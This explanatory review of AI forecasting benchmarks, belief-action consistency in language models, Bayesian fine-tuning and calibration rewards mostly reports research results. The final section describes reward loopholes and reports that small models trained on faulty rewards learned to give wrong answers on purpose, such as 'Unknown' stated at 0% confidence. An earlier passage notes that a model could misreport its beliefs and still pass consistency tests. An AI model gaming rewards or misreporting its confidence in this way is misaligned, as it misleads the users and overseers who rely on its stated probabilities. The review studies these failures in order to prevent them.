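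The systems had matched superforecasters on dataset questions in May. Computers are well suited to these questions, which depend largely on looking up past data and calculating base rates. In July, Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters on market questions, which often require judgement about one-off events. The Forecasting Research Institute said that the uncertainty ranges overlap substantially, and that the results are more consistent with parity than with AI being ahead.

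Metaculus' *FutureEval* is a useful check because it uses new human forecasts every season. Developers enter bots for prize money, and paid professional forecasters answer some of the same questions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compares ten of these professionals with a team of the ten best bots. A negative score means the professionals did better.

| Season | Bot team's score per question |
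|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The summer gap of 0.26 points was not statistically significant (p = 0.935). Individually, four of the ten professionals still beat every bot. The result also applies only to the best bots, since a team of all 274 bots scored −12.1.

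Results were similar in the Metaculus Cup, a separate tournament of about fifty questions. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reports that humans took the first two places in spring 2026 and a system from the firm Preseen came third. In August a bot led the summer cup, and AI systems held five of the top ten places. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) wrote that he now thought AI systems were close to human performance, though he had not thought so a year earlier. He works with Preseen, so he has a stake in the claim, but the rankings are public.

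All these contests rank forecasters by overall accuracy. A system could match the superforecasters with worse calibration and better resolution, or the reverse. So even if Cassi's system and a superforecaster have equal scores, their 70% forecasts may not be equally reliable.

### The human baseline and the market price

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes the ForecastBench result in *Not So Fast*. It points out that the superforecasters made their forecasts in July 2024, mostly alone and with little chance to update them, whereas they usually work in teams and revise. The AI systems have kept improving since then. They have also answered different questions from the superforecasters, so the comparison depends on a statistical adjustment for difficulty, which the Forecasting Research Institute acknowledges becomes less reliable with time.

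The Metaculus results answer part of this objection, since the professionals and bots forecast in the same months. Good Judgment cited Metaculus as evidence of a large human lead, which existed in the seasons up to mid-2025 but not in the two in 2026. Because Metaculus questions are all short-term, the results can't show whether people are still better at forecasting over longer periods.

Good Judgment's other main objection is that a system can match the crowd's accuracy on market questions by repeating the market price, with no judgement of its own. For each of these questions, ForecastBench gives forecasters a recent market price, which is in effect a crowd's probability. GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices.

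The pseudonymous analyst Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, tested how much ForecastBench's forecasters added to the market price. The benchmark scores each forecaster by subtracting the market's squared error from the forecaster's. Of 527 entries, 442 were significantly worse than the market, and none was significantly better after a correction for the number of tests. On an index where always answering 50% scores 50, the benchmark's own baseline models scored 51.5 without the market price and 68.1 with it. Submitting the price unchanged would have scored 70.9.

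The comparison behind the figure of 442 is somewhat unfair to the entrants, because it uses the price on the day their forecasts were due, which was ten days newer and more accurate than the one they had been shown. Even compared with the older price, 204 of the 273 entries on the public leaderboard (75%) did no better.

Cassi's system and the superforecasters are the two exceptions. On average, Cassi's squared error was 0.022 below the market's and the superforecasters' was 0.017 below. Each difference was significant in a test that did not correct for multiple comparisons, but with 527 entries, some could beat the market by chance. Dominus calculates that if the 90 or so entries that were not clearly worse than the market had no real advantage, about two would still appear to beat it.

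Dominus replies that he did not pick these two, because others had already named them. This defense holds for the superforecasters, who were the obvious comparison from the start. It is less convincing for Cassi, which the institute had named because of its high score on the same leaderboard. A fair test would choose the system now and score it only on questions that resolve later.

The copying objection also applies less to the comparison with humans than to the raw scores, because the superforecasters saw the market prices too. One of them wrote that a market price of 36% seemed about right. If both sides started from the same crowd forecast, copying alone can't explain why Cassi did as well as the superforecasters. A forecast close to the market price doesn't prove copying either, because two good forecasters should often agree.

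Some other evidence suggests that people can improve on a market. According to Good Judgment, superforecasters beat the market on US interest-rate decisions in a *Financial Times* test, while an AI system only matched the market and relied heavily on market data. Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) reports a Brier score of 0.086 for superforecasters and 0.101 for the market across 16 US Senate races in November 2026, with one race still uncounted. No AI system took part, and races on the same night are not independent, since a national swing can make a forecaster look good in many states at once.

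The Forecasting Research Institute announced a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026, which would replace the 2024 baseline. It does not appear to have published results by early December.

### AI progress and conditional questions

Forecasters who do well on one kind of question may do poorly on another. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, writes that top human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. In summer 2026 they gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems, which are famous problems in mathematics, before the end of the year, and AI then solved one. This surprise alone is weak evidence of miscalibration, because about one in twenty events given a 5% chance should happen, but repeated errors in the same direction are stronger evidence.

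AI systems are also weak at conditional questions, which ask how likely one event is if another happens, such as a stock market crash if the Democrats win the next election. About a year before Alexander's article, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems did significantly worse on these than on ordinary questions and didn't seem to fully understand what a condition meant. The experts he spoke to expected gradual improvement but thought the systems were still worse than top superforecasters. Conditional questions are also slow to score, because a forecast that assumes a Democratic victory can't be checked if the Republicans win.

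People who ask conditional questions often want to know about causal effects, which are even harder to estimate. Suppose a recession makes a Democratic victory more likely and then continues after the election. The correct probability of a bad economy given a Democratic victory is then high, even if the Democrats do nothing to cause it. Someone who read that probability as the effect of electing Democrats would be wrong, even if the forecast were perfectly calibrated.

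According to Alexander, the institute is studying this with *Freeciv*, a strategy game that researchers can replay from any saved position. They can change one decision, run the game many times and count the outcomes, which gives them the true conditional and causal probabilities to compare with a model's forecasts.

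## Do models act on the probabilities they state?

A well-calibrated probability of disease helps a patient only if the decision about treatment follows from it. Language models often choose actions that don't fit the probabilities they state, although the gap is small in some recent models that reason before answering. Some mismatches are decision errors, while others occur because the model bases its choice on a different probability from the one it states.

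### When to treat

The calculation from the umbrella example also applies to treatment. Suppose a missed disease costs 9, a needless treatment costs 1, and correct choices cost nothing. If p is the probability of disease, treating has an expected cost of 1 − p and not treating 9p, so treatment is the better choice above 10%. In general,

threshold = cost of needless treatment / (cost of needless treatment + cost of missed disease)

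*Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (2026) traces the medical version of this rule to Pauker and Kassirer, who in 1980 put the threshold at harm / (harm + benefit).

A model that gives a 20% probability of disease should therefore recommend treatment, because the expected loss is 0.8 with treatment and 1.8 without it. It may still recommend against treatment, perhaps because the patient is probably healthy. That reasoning amounts to using a 50% threshold, which would be right only if both errors were equally bad. Alternatively, the model may have used a different probability, such as 5%, when it made the choice.

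### Splitting regret in two

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, measure how much a model loses through poor probabilities and how much through choices that don't fit them. They compare three actions:

- the action the model chooses
- the action that would be best if the model's stated probability were correct
- the action that is best given the true probability

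Total regret is the expected loss of the model's chosen action minus that of the best action, both calculated with the true probability. It is the sum of belief loss and the optimization residual. Belief loss is the extra expected loss from taking the action that the model's stated probability implies instead of the best one. The optimization residual is the extra expected loss from taking the chosen action instead of the one that the stated probability implies.

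Suppose the true probability of disease is 30% and the losses are 9 and 1 as before. The expected loss is 0.7 with treatment and 2.7 without it, so failing to treat adds 2.0.

| Stated probability | Model's choice | Choice implied by the stated probability | Belief loss | Optimization residual | Total regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Don't treat | Treat | 0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 5% | Don't treat | Don't treat | 2.0 | 0 | 2.0 |
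| 5% | Treat | Don't treat | 2.0 | −2.0 | 0 |

The stated 20% is ten points too low, but it causes no belief loss because 20% and 30% are both above the 10% threshold. *Bellman Language Models* (2026) proves that an error in a probability causes no loss unless a decision threshold lies between the estimate and the true probability. In the last row, the model makes a better choice than the one its stated probability implies, so the residual is negative. This can happen if the model chose using a more accurate probability than the one it reported.

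To average over problems with different costs, Sun and colleagues divide each regret by the largest possible regret. The maximum is 9 in this example, so a regret of 2.0 becomes 0.22.

### Simple and harder inferences

Sun and colleagues tested ten models from five families, eight of them at two levels of reasoning. Each prompt contained a table of past cases with yes/no outcomes and up to five yes/no features, followed by a new case. The true probability of a positive outcome depended only on how many features were present. The models stated a probability in one conversation and made decisions in others, under nine pairs of error costs.

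With no features or one, four reasoning models had zero regret at every threshold: GPT-5.5 with medium reasoning, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro with high reasoning. With five features, every model made errors that increased its regret.

| Model and reasoning level | Belief loss | Optimization residual | Total regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, medium | 0.017 | 0.005 | 0.021 |
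| GPT-5.5, none | 0.015 | 0.019 | 0.034 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, high | 0.016 | 0.007 | 0.022 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, high | 0.020 | −0.002 | 0.018 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B, none | 0.031 | 0.061 | 0.093 |

(Some rows don't add up exactly because of rounding.) For the models that reasoned, most of the regret was belief loss. Turning off reasoning left GPT-5.5's belief loss about the same but roughly quadrupled its optimization residual.

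Some of the belief loss comes from the test's assumption that features are interchangeable, which the prompt doesn't state. The reference probability combines all past cases with the same number of features as the new case, but a model could reasonably look only at past cases identical to it. If two of five features are present, only about 5 of the 50 past cases with two features are identical to the new one, so the two methods can give quite different answers. When Sun and colleagues used the frequency among identical cases as the reference, average regret with five features fell by 25%. For GPT-5.5 with medium reasoning, it fell to about zero, so most of that model's apparent errors came from reading the problem differently.

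### Training beliefs, decisions or both

Sun and colleagues then trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, with reinforcement learning, which makes answers that earn a higher reward more likely. They compared four methods:

- Belief training rewarded stated probabilities for being close to the true ones.
- Decision training rewarded choices for having low total regret.
- Mixed training used half of the examples for beliefs and half for decisions, in separate conversations.
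- Sequential training had the model state a probability and then choose in the same conversation. It rewarded the probability for accuracy and the choice for fitting that probability.

They did this for three tasks with known probabilities: the tables of past cases, weather reports from which the model decided whether to issue a hail warning, and clinical notes from which it decided whether to refer a patient for further infection tests. They tested each trained model in two formats, with the probability and the choice either in separate conversations or one after the other in the same one. The weather task gave the sharpest contrasts. The table shows changes from the untrained model, so negative numbers are improvements.

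| Training | Belief loss | Total regret, separate conversations | Total regret, same conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief | −0.125 | −0.024 | −0.111 |
| Decision | −0.020 | −0.184 | −0.032 |
| Mixed | −0.136 | −0.159 | −0.123 |
| Sequential | −0.136 | −0.008 | −0.122 |

Belief training greatly improved the probabilities that models stated but hardly improved the choices they made in a separate conversation. BayesBench found a similar gap. Larger models were better at identifying a viewer's type but worse at predicting the viewer's next rating.

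By contrast, decision training made the model's hail warnings much better, but they agreed with its stated probabilities 12 percentage points less often. Agreement between beliefs and actions is therefore not a measure of good decisions. Sun and colleagues suggest that the model learned to go straight from the evidence to the action, without forming a probability that it could report. The warnings improved less when the model stated a probability first, partly because the untrained model already did better in that format.

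In the weather task, sequential training reduced regret only when the stated probability was still in the conversation, while mixed training reduced it whether or not the probability was there. The clinical task showed the same pattern less strongly, with sequential training reducing regret by 0.114 when the probability was in the conversation and by 0.042 when it wasn't. On the tables, keeping the probability in the conversation made little difference to the effect of sequential training, and decision training reduced regret by only 0.015.

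The first three methods gave broadly similar results when repeated with Llama-3.1-8B. On the tables, for example, belief training reduced belief loss by 0.051 but had no clear effect on choices in separate conversations. Sequential training did worse than it had with Qwen. It left clinical decisions unchanged and made hail warnings slightly worse, even in the format used for training.

The improvements extended to decisions that were not in the training data. Qwen models trained on four cost thresholds for the tables did about as well on five others. In the clinical task, the gains from decision and mixed training carried over to a version with a third option, deferring the decision.

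### Bets, searches and penalties

Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, looked for the gap between belief and action in more practical settings. They tested seven models that are now old, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In one experiment, the models stated probabilities for questions from Metaculus and then bet up to $100 at the market's odds. A model that gives an event a 70% probability should bet on it if the market gives 50%. No model chose the side favoured by its stated probability in more than 79% of cases, and the GPT models often did so in less than half. Most of the models could bet correctly, since six of the seven always chose the right side when the event was a fair coin landing heads.

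The market price is also evidence, so a model that first said 70% and then saw a market price of 80% might reasonably raise its estimate towards 80%. That would explain a smaller bet against the event, but not a bet on it. The sides a model chose under two different betting goals had a correlation of about 0.9, so the models were apparently not betting at random, even when they bet against their stated probabilities.

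Pal and colleagues also offered the models a search tool that always gave the right answer. Most models were only moderately more likely to use it when their confidence was low. When a user told the models that their answers were wrong, the models sometimes gave up answers they were confident in and defended ones they doubted. Better-calibrated models acted only slightly more consistently with their confidence. The rank correlation between calibration and consistency averaged 0.17 across the experiments, though seven models are a small sample.

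A model can also act on low confidence by leaving a question unanswered. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) scored answers much as Kalai and colleagues had proposed for benchmarks, with penalties of up to 100 points for a wrong answer. With a penalty of 10, answering is worthwhile only if confidence is at least 91%, and with a penalty of 100, only if it is at least 99%. The models answered almost every question, however high the penalty.

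Wang and colleagues then had a program apply the threshold to each model's stated confidence. On a set of very hard exam questions with penalties of 10 or more, this raised GPT-5-mini's score from −0.54 to −0.09 on a scale adjusted for the size of the penalty. The stated confidence was therefore useful information that the model had failed to act on. But it was still too high for the program to do better than abstaining every time, which would have scored zero.

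### Could any costs explain the choices?

A model that states a 20% chance that a patient needs treatment, then declines to treat, may be giving heavy weight to the harm of needless treatment. If it wasn't told how to weigh the possible harms, the choice alone doesn't show a mistake. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) therefore derives conditions that a model's choices must meet if they are based on its stated probabilities, whatever weights it uses.

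Their first condition is that the stated probability must include everything the model's choices reveal about the outcome. Suppose a model gives each of 100 patients a 30% probability of disease, then diagnoses the disease in 50 of them. If 20 of those 50 have it, compared with 10 of the other 50, the model's diagnoses separate sick patients from healthy ones better than its probabilities do. The relative weight given to missed diagnoses and false alarms can't explain this, because it is the same for every patient.

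The second condition is that as the stated probability rises, the choices shift towards actions that make more sense if the disease is present. Yamin and colleagues proved that if both conditions hold, some set of costs can explain the choices, even if those choices are partly random.

The study tested GPT-5 at two levels of reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout on four diagnosis tasks. All 16 combinations of model and task failed the first condition, though the failures were mostly small for the stronger models, GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1. Adding the model's choice to its stated probability reduced the error in predicting the true diagnosis by an average of 5% to 6% for these models and 15% for Llama. Nine combinations clearly met the second condition, six were consistent with a weaker form of it, and one clearly violated it. Meeting both conditions would not prove that a model's reports are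 sincere, because a sufficiently sophisticated model could misreport its beliefs and still pass.

*Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from the same group, estimates the costs that best explain a model's choices. The researchers told models which costs to use and checked whether the estimates changed to match. The estimates usually moved in the right direction, but many stopped short or overshot, and a minority moved the wrong way. Sun and colleagues summarise this as a tendency to revert to the models' own preferences, which describes the cases that stopped short but not those that overshot.

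The models also described their own costs poorly. The costs that GPT-5 reported with high reasoning were consistent with 58% of its choices. The estimated costs were consistent with 75%, but they had been fitted to those choices.

### Poor decisions or the wrong number?

When a model's choice contradicts its stated probability, it may have applied the costs badly, or it may have based the choice on something other than that probability. One way to tell these apart is to give the model only a probability and the costs, so that it has nothing left to estimate. Sun and colleagues did this with GPT-5.5, using the probabilities it had stated earlier. The table shows how often its choices matched those probabilities.

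| Reasoning | Separate conversations | Same conversation | Probability supplied without the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.0% | 89.9% | 87.7% |
| Medium | 98.4% | 99.8% | 100% |

Without reasoning, GPT-5.5 still made the wrong choice about one time in eight when it was given the probability and only had to compare expected costs. This suggests poor decision-making, although the model may not have fully relied on the probability it was given. With reasoning, the few mismatches disappeared, so the model had probably been using a different probability when choosing than the one it stated.

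In a similar experiment, Yamin and colleagues added GPT-5's own stated probability to the medical evidence, and its choices became fully consistent with a single loss function. But the estimated loss function also changed, because GPT-5 deferred less often when given the probability. This test therefore needs care, since supplying a probability can change how a model decides as well as what it believes.

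Researchers can also vary the penalties for each kind of error and see where the model's choice switches. A model that acts on a probability of 35% should treat at thresholds of 10%, 20% and 30%, and at none above that. If it switches once, but at 60%, it may be acting on a different probability or weighing the errors differently from the instructions. If it treats at a threshold of 40% but not at 30%, no single probability fits both choices. In Sun and colleagues' experiments, GPT-5.5 with medium reasoning always chose consistently across thresholds, while Qwen 3.6 without reasoning did so in only 45% of the cases with five features.

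A third test is to ask for the probability and the choice in the same reply. In *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026) first asked small models for a probability based on the evidence alone, then added the costs and asked for a probability and a choice. The models made both kinds of error, choosing actions that contradicted the probability in the same reply and changing their probabilities when only the costs had changed. *When Policies Change Probabilities* (2026) found a harmful shift of this kind in automated code review. With the same decision threshold, the probabilities that four AI reviewers gave when an error had a high cost led to worse decisions than those they gave when costs were equal.

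Some disagreement between separate conversations is unavoidable, because a model may reason differently each time. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) found that for two models, about half of the variation in stated probabilities for the same case depended on which line of reasoning the model followed. A mismatch between conversations is therefore weaker evidence of a fault than a contradiction within a single reply.

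Smolin and Wilder also provide the best evidence that the probabilities strong models state are close to what drives their choices. They asked nine models 16 questions about each of 500 cases in three areas: screening for kidney disease, the deception game Werewolf, and predicting the results of social science experiments. From some of a model's answers about a case, they estimated a single hidden degree of belief and used it to predict the other answers. This worked well for the most capable models, and for the best of them the stated probability alone gave over 90% of the predictive performance. Such predictions can't establish a cause, but in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) changed how often a model abstained by altering its internal confidence signal.

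Smolin and Wilder's predictions mainly test whether a model ranks cases consistently, which a model could do while using the wrong threshold. They therefore gave the same decision rule in three forms: act above a probability of 33%, count a missed case as twice as bad as a false alarm, or take a bet that pays 2 to 1. GPT-5.6 Terra's choices were close to the instructed threshold in all three. Weaker models used different thresholds for the three forms, often a higher one when the choice was described as a bet. Since the evidence about each case was the same, those differences are more likely to come from how the models applied the rule than from their probability estimates.

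## Can training make a model a better Bayesian reasoner?

Training can improve how a model updates on evidence and how well its stated probabilities match its accuracy. The gains are smaller on new subjects, and they can disappear when the same kind of question takes a different form. Most of the evidence comes from models with fewer than 10 billion parameters.

### Copying an exact Bayesian

The flight-booking experiment with a "Bayesian assistant" comes from *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Sha and colleagues, *Nature Communications*, 2026). In each of five rounds, an assistant sees three flights, described by departure time, duration, number of stops and price. It recommends one to a simulated user and then learns which one the user chose. The user never states a preference. For each feature, a user can have a strong or weak preference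 for high or low values, or no preference, which gives 624 possible users.

The Bayesian assistant starts by treating all 624 sets of preferences as equally likely. After each choice, it updates their probabilities according to which are compatible with that choice. After every round, Qiu and colleagues tested each assistant on 100 new sets of flights.

| Assistant | Correct after one round | Correct after five rounds |
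|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 37% | 37% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 37% | 40% |
| Llama 3 8B | 36% | 38% |
| Llama 3 70B | 45% | 58% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 37% | 37% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 42% | 49% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 40% | 42% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | 51% |
| People | 39% | 47% |
| Bayesian assistant | 58% | 81% |

Random guessing gives 33%. Even the exact program scores well below 100%, because five choices don't fully reveal a user's preferences. The human figures come from 720 participants, who played the assistant for 48 of the simulated users.

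Qiu and colleagues tried several ways to help Gemma 2 9B without training it further. The accuracy of its recommendations stayed below 40% when they asked it to think step by step, gave it 30 rounds instead of five, or replaced the descriptions with plain numbers. Accuracy was still only 38% when they put the Bayesian assistant's conclusions about the user into the prompt, so Gemma also failed to use the right beliefs when it had them. None of the models in the table was trained to reason at length. The near-exact updates that Filbry and colleagues saw in reasoning models suggest that current models might start out more accurate.

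The researchers then fine-tuned three of the models in two ways on 6,240 conversations. In Bayesian teaching, the model learned to imitate the Bayesian assistant's recommendations, including the wrong ones. In oracle teaching, it learned to recommend the flight the user actually chose. The table shows accuracy after five rounds on flights and on two tasks not used in training.

| Model and training | Flights | Hotels | Web shopping |
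|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, original | 37% | 37% | 54% |
| Gemma 2 9B, oracle | 61% | 53% | 61% |
| Gemma 2 9B, Bayesian | 76% | 66% | 73% |
| Llama 3 8B, original | 38% | 41% | 59% |
| Llama 3 8B, oracle | 62% | 56% | 63% |
| Llama 3 8B, Bayesian | 75% | 65% | 70% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, original | 37% | 36% | 43% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, oracle | 53% | 48% | 66% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, Bayesian | 68% | 59% | 69% |

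The hotel task closely resembles the flight task, with distance, price, rating and amenities as the features. Web shopping is more realistic because it uses descriptions of real products, and a user might want a shirt that is machine washable or a bed that is easy to assemble. An exact Bayesian program is hard to write for such open-ended preferences, so Qiu and colleagues used models trained directly on shopping as the upper bound. Those models reached 81% to 84%. Bayesian teaching on flights produced about half to two thirds of the improvement that direct training did.

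Part of this transfer probably has little to do with Bayes' rule. Oracle teaching also improved performance on the shopping task, and for Qwen it worked nearly as well as Bayesian teaching. All three tasks involve repeated choices from a list, with feedback after each choice, so a model could improve just by learning to use the feedback.

Qiu and colleagues also tested the models on the flight choices of 500 real people, and here the Bayesian-taught models did better than the exact Bayesian program. People's choices often contradicted their stated preferences, but the program assumes they never do, so one careless choice counts against the correct hypothesis. In a related test with simulated users, the program's accuracy fell from 81% to 68% when one earlier choice was random, and to 42% when three were. The problem is in the program's likelihoods, and a version that allowed for careless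 choices would probably do better.

### Why good guesses teach more than right answers

An invented example shows how a teacher who is often wrong can get better results than one who is always right. A user picks a cheap, short flight over an expensive, long one. In the next round, the user must choose between a cheap, long flight and an expensive, short one. Suppose that 70% of the users who made the same first choice would now take the cheap flight.

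The Bayesian assistant recommends the cheap flight every time and is wrong for 30% of these users. The oracle recommends the cheap flight to 70% of them and the short flight to the rest. But the conversation up to that point is the same for both groups, so it doesn't explain why the oracle's answers differ. If a model were trained on five such conversations with the oracle's answers, there would be a 16% chance that most of those answers recommended the short flight. The Bayesian assistant's answers always favour the option the evidence supports.

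With enough data, a model should learn the same thing from the oracle's answers as from Bayesian teaching. The log-loss argument for pretraining applies here too: a network that fits the true choices perfectly would give the cheap flight a probability of 70%, and its top recommendation would match the Bayesian one. On this account, Bayesian teaching helps because it removes noise from a limited set of examples. But Qiu and colleagues saw no significant improvement from adding examples, so a shortage of data may not be the whole explanation.

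The researchers ruled out two simpler explanations for why Bayesian teaching worked better than oracle teaching. The first was that the Bayesian assistant's occasional errors might keep a model from memorising its training data. To test this, they trained Gemma on oracle answers after randomly replacing 40% of them with wrong ones. Its final accuracy was 45%, compared with 76% from Bayesian teaching. The second was that the Bayesian assistant might have helped because its prior matched the simulated users. When the researchers gave it a prior taken from Gemma's own assumptions, the trained model reached 71%, and with the opposite prior it reached 66%, both below 76% but above the 61% from oracle teaching.

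Bayesian teaching trains the model to copy the assistant's best guess but not to estimate how likely that guess is to be right, a limit these accuracy figures don't show. A recommendation with a posterior probability of 51% looks the same in the training data as one with 99%.

### What changed inside the models

Correct recommendations alone don't establish that a model has Bayesian beliefs. In *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs*, Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues therefore examined the activations of Qiu and colleagues' models. They set four requirements, and reached these verdicts mainly from Gemma:

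| Requirement | Original | Oracle | Bayesian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acts: its recommendations follow the Bayesian pattern | No | Yes | Yes |
| Represents: its activations contain the right beliefs | No | Yes | Yes |
| Uses: changing those beliefs changes its recommendations | No | No | Partly |
| Computes: it turns beliefs into choices by expected utility | No | No | Partly |

The Bayesian-taught model agreed with the Bayesian assistant in 84% of cases, and the oracle-taught model did so in 69%. Both meet the requirement on actions, because the order of the evidence did not significantly affect them and noisy evidence affected them roughly as it should. But their mistakes differed. When the Bayesian-taught model was wrong, it gave an average probability of 52% to the assistant's second choice and 17% to its last, compared with 48% and 26% for the oracle-taught model.

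Tsvilodub and colleagues looked for beliefs by training linear probes on the activations in each of the network's 42 layers. The beliefs became readable between layers 15 and 25. At the best layer, the KL divergence between the probe's output and the correct belief before the last round was 0.25 for the Bayesian-taught model and 0.40 for the oracle-taught one. A uniform distribution over the possible preferences would give a divergence between 0.62 and 0.77, depending on the feature.

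The researchers then injected beliefs by averaging the activations from 500 conversations in which the correct belief about one feature was strong, such as a clear preference for short flights, and blending this average into the model's activations during a new conversation. A model that uses its beliefs should change its recommendation if the new belief favours another flight, and otherwise keep it. Averaged over these two cases, the Bayesian-taught model responded correctly 77% of the time and the oracle-taught model 52%. A model that never changes its answer would score 50%. Random changes of the same size to the activations had almost no effect.

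This only partly meets the requirement, because 77% is well short of perfect and the injection had to cover eight layers and more than 30 tokens to work well. The researchers also chose those settings using the Bayesian-taught model, which may have disadvantaged the oracle-taught model.

Swapping beliefs between the two models helped separate the quality of the beliefs from how each model uses them. The oracle-taught model's score rose from 52% to 61% when it was given the Bayesian-taught model's beliefs, and the Bayesian-taught model's score fell from 77% to 61% when it was given the oracle-taught model's beliefs. Better beliefs therefore help, but the oracle-taught model still uses them less well than the Bayesian-taught model does.

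The researchers also passed the beliefs found by the probes to a program that calculates expected utility. Using the Bayesian-taught model's beliefs, the program agreed with the Bayesian assistant in 86% of cases, only two percentage points more than the model itself. Using the oracle-taught model's beliefs, it agreed in 78% of cases, nine points more than that model. So the Bayesian-taught model makes choices about as good as its beliefs allow, while the oracle-taught model holds information that it doesn't use. Because the program does the calculation outside the model, this comparison doesn't establish that the network itself computes expected utility.

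The results are weaker for the other two models. Injected beliefs had a smaller effect in Llama and almost none in Qwen. In Qwen, the external program also improved both trained versions by about the same amount, 7 points for the Bayesian-taught one and 6 for the oracle-taught one. Qiu and colleagues had already found a similar difference between models when they asked them to rate the user's preferences. Recommendations calculated from Gemma's ratings rose from 48% to 72% correct after Bayesian teaching, while those calculated from Qwen's rose only from 34% to 36%. Qwen learned to recommend better flights, but neither method found beliefs that would explain the improvement.

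### A reward for honest probabilities

To get honest percentages, developers need a training signal that depends on them. Suppose a model gives an answer that has a probability p of being right, and states a probability q. Under the Brier score, the penalty is (1 − q)² if the answer is right and q² if it is wrong. The expected penalty is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The last term doesn't depend on q, so the penalty is smallest when q = p. Overstating or understating the probability by 20 points adds 0.04 to the penalty.

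Reasoning models usually train on a simpler reward, 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Its expected value is p, the probability that the answer is right, whatever confidence the model states, so "99%" earns as much as "70%". The effect is worse for a typed-decision model, whose output is the probability itself, because the reward then favours certainty, as training on human ratings does. *SanSi* (2026) avoids this by subtracting from the reward the probability that the model assigned to its answer.

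The Brier score has a loophole when a model also chooses its answer. A model that deliberately gives a wrong answer and states 0% gets a perfect score. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, closed the loophole by adding the two rewards together:

reward = c − (q − c)², where c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one

If the model states the true probability, its expected reward is p − p(1 − p) = p². This rises with p, so the model does best by giving the answer most likely to be right and then stating its true probability. For an answer with a 70% chance of being right, the expected rewards are:

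| Reward | States 70% | States 100% | Wrong on purpose, states 0% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right or wrong only | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0 |
| Brier score only | −0.21 | −0.30 | 0 |
| Sum of the two | 0.49 | 0.40 | 0 |

If the Brier score has double weight, the expected reward is p − 2p(1 − p), where p is the model's chance of answering correctly. This is negative whenever p is below 50%, so the model does better to give up on hard questions. If the logarithmic score is added to the right/wrong reward instead, the model gets a higher expected reward from deliberate errors whenever p is below about 65%.

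Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) showed in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* that small models learn to exploit these loopholes. When they trained a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters on the Brier score alone, its accuracy fell to almost zero, and some models trained on faulty rewards answered "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. Doubling the weight on the Brier score lowered accuracy where the argument predicts it would. On a set of reading questions, accuracy was 53% on the easy ones and 10% on the hard ones, compared with 63% and 21% under the right/wrong reward. Damani and colleagues' equal weighting left both figures almost unchanged. On one mathematics dataset, though, doubling the weight did no harm even on hard problems, so models don't always learn to exploit a loophole when one exists.

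If developers know the right answers, they can skip reinforcement learning and use a proper scoring rule directly as the training loss. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) notes that this reaches the same optimum without the randomness of sampling. Developers need rewards when they observe only the result of the action taken. For example, a company that sends a message to the wrong department may not learn which department was right. In *SanSi*'s comparison on a typed-decision model, both methods were about 72% accurate, and the calibration error averaged 0.076 with the reward and 0.093 with the direct loss.

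### Accuracy and calibration before and after

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B separately on reading questions and on mathematics. They removed some of the paragraphs needed to answer the reading questions, so that the model had good reason to be unsure. They then tested each trained model on the kind of question it was trained on and on several other datasets.

| Training | Accuracy, same kind | ECE, same kind | Accuracy, other datasets | ECE, other datasets |
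|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading: none | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Reading: right/wrong | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Reading: combined reward | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |
| Mathematics: none | 56.1% | 0.39 | 47.8% | 0.45 |
| Mathematics: right/wrong | 72.9% | 0.26 | 52.5% | 0.49 |
| Mathematics: combined reward | 72.7% | 0.10 | 50.9% | 0.25 |

The combined reward barely lowered accuracy on the kind of question used in training, and it reduced the calibration error much more than the right/wrong reward did. On other datasets, the right/wrong reward made calibration worse than before training. The combined reward roughly halved the original error there, but the remaining average gap of 21 to 25 percentage points is still large. Damani and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that their models may still assign high confidence to several contradictory answers.

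The model also learned to write an analysis of its uncertainty before stating a percentage, but most of the benefit came from the reward. The reading model's error on the reading questions was 0.09 without the analysis, while a model trained on right/wrong rewards had an error of 0.34 even when told to write one.

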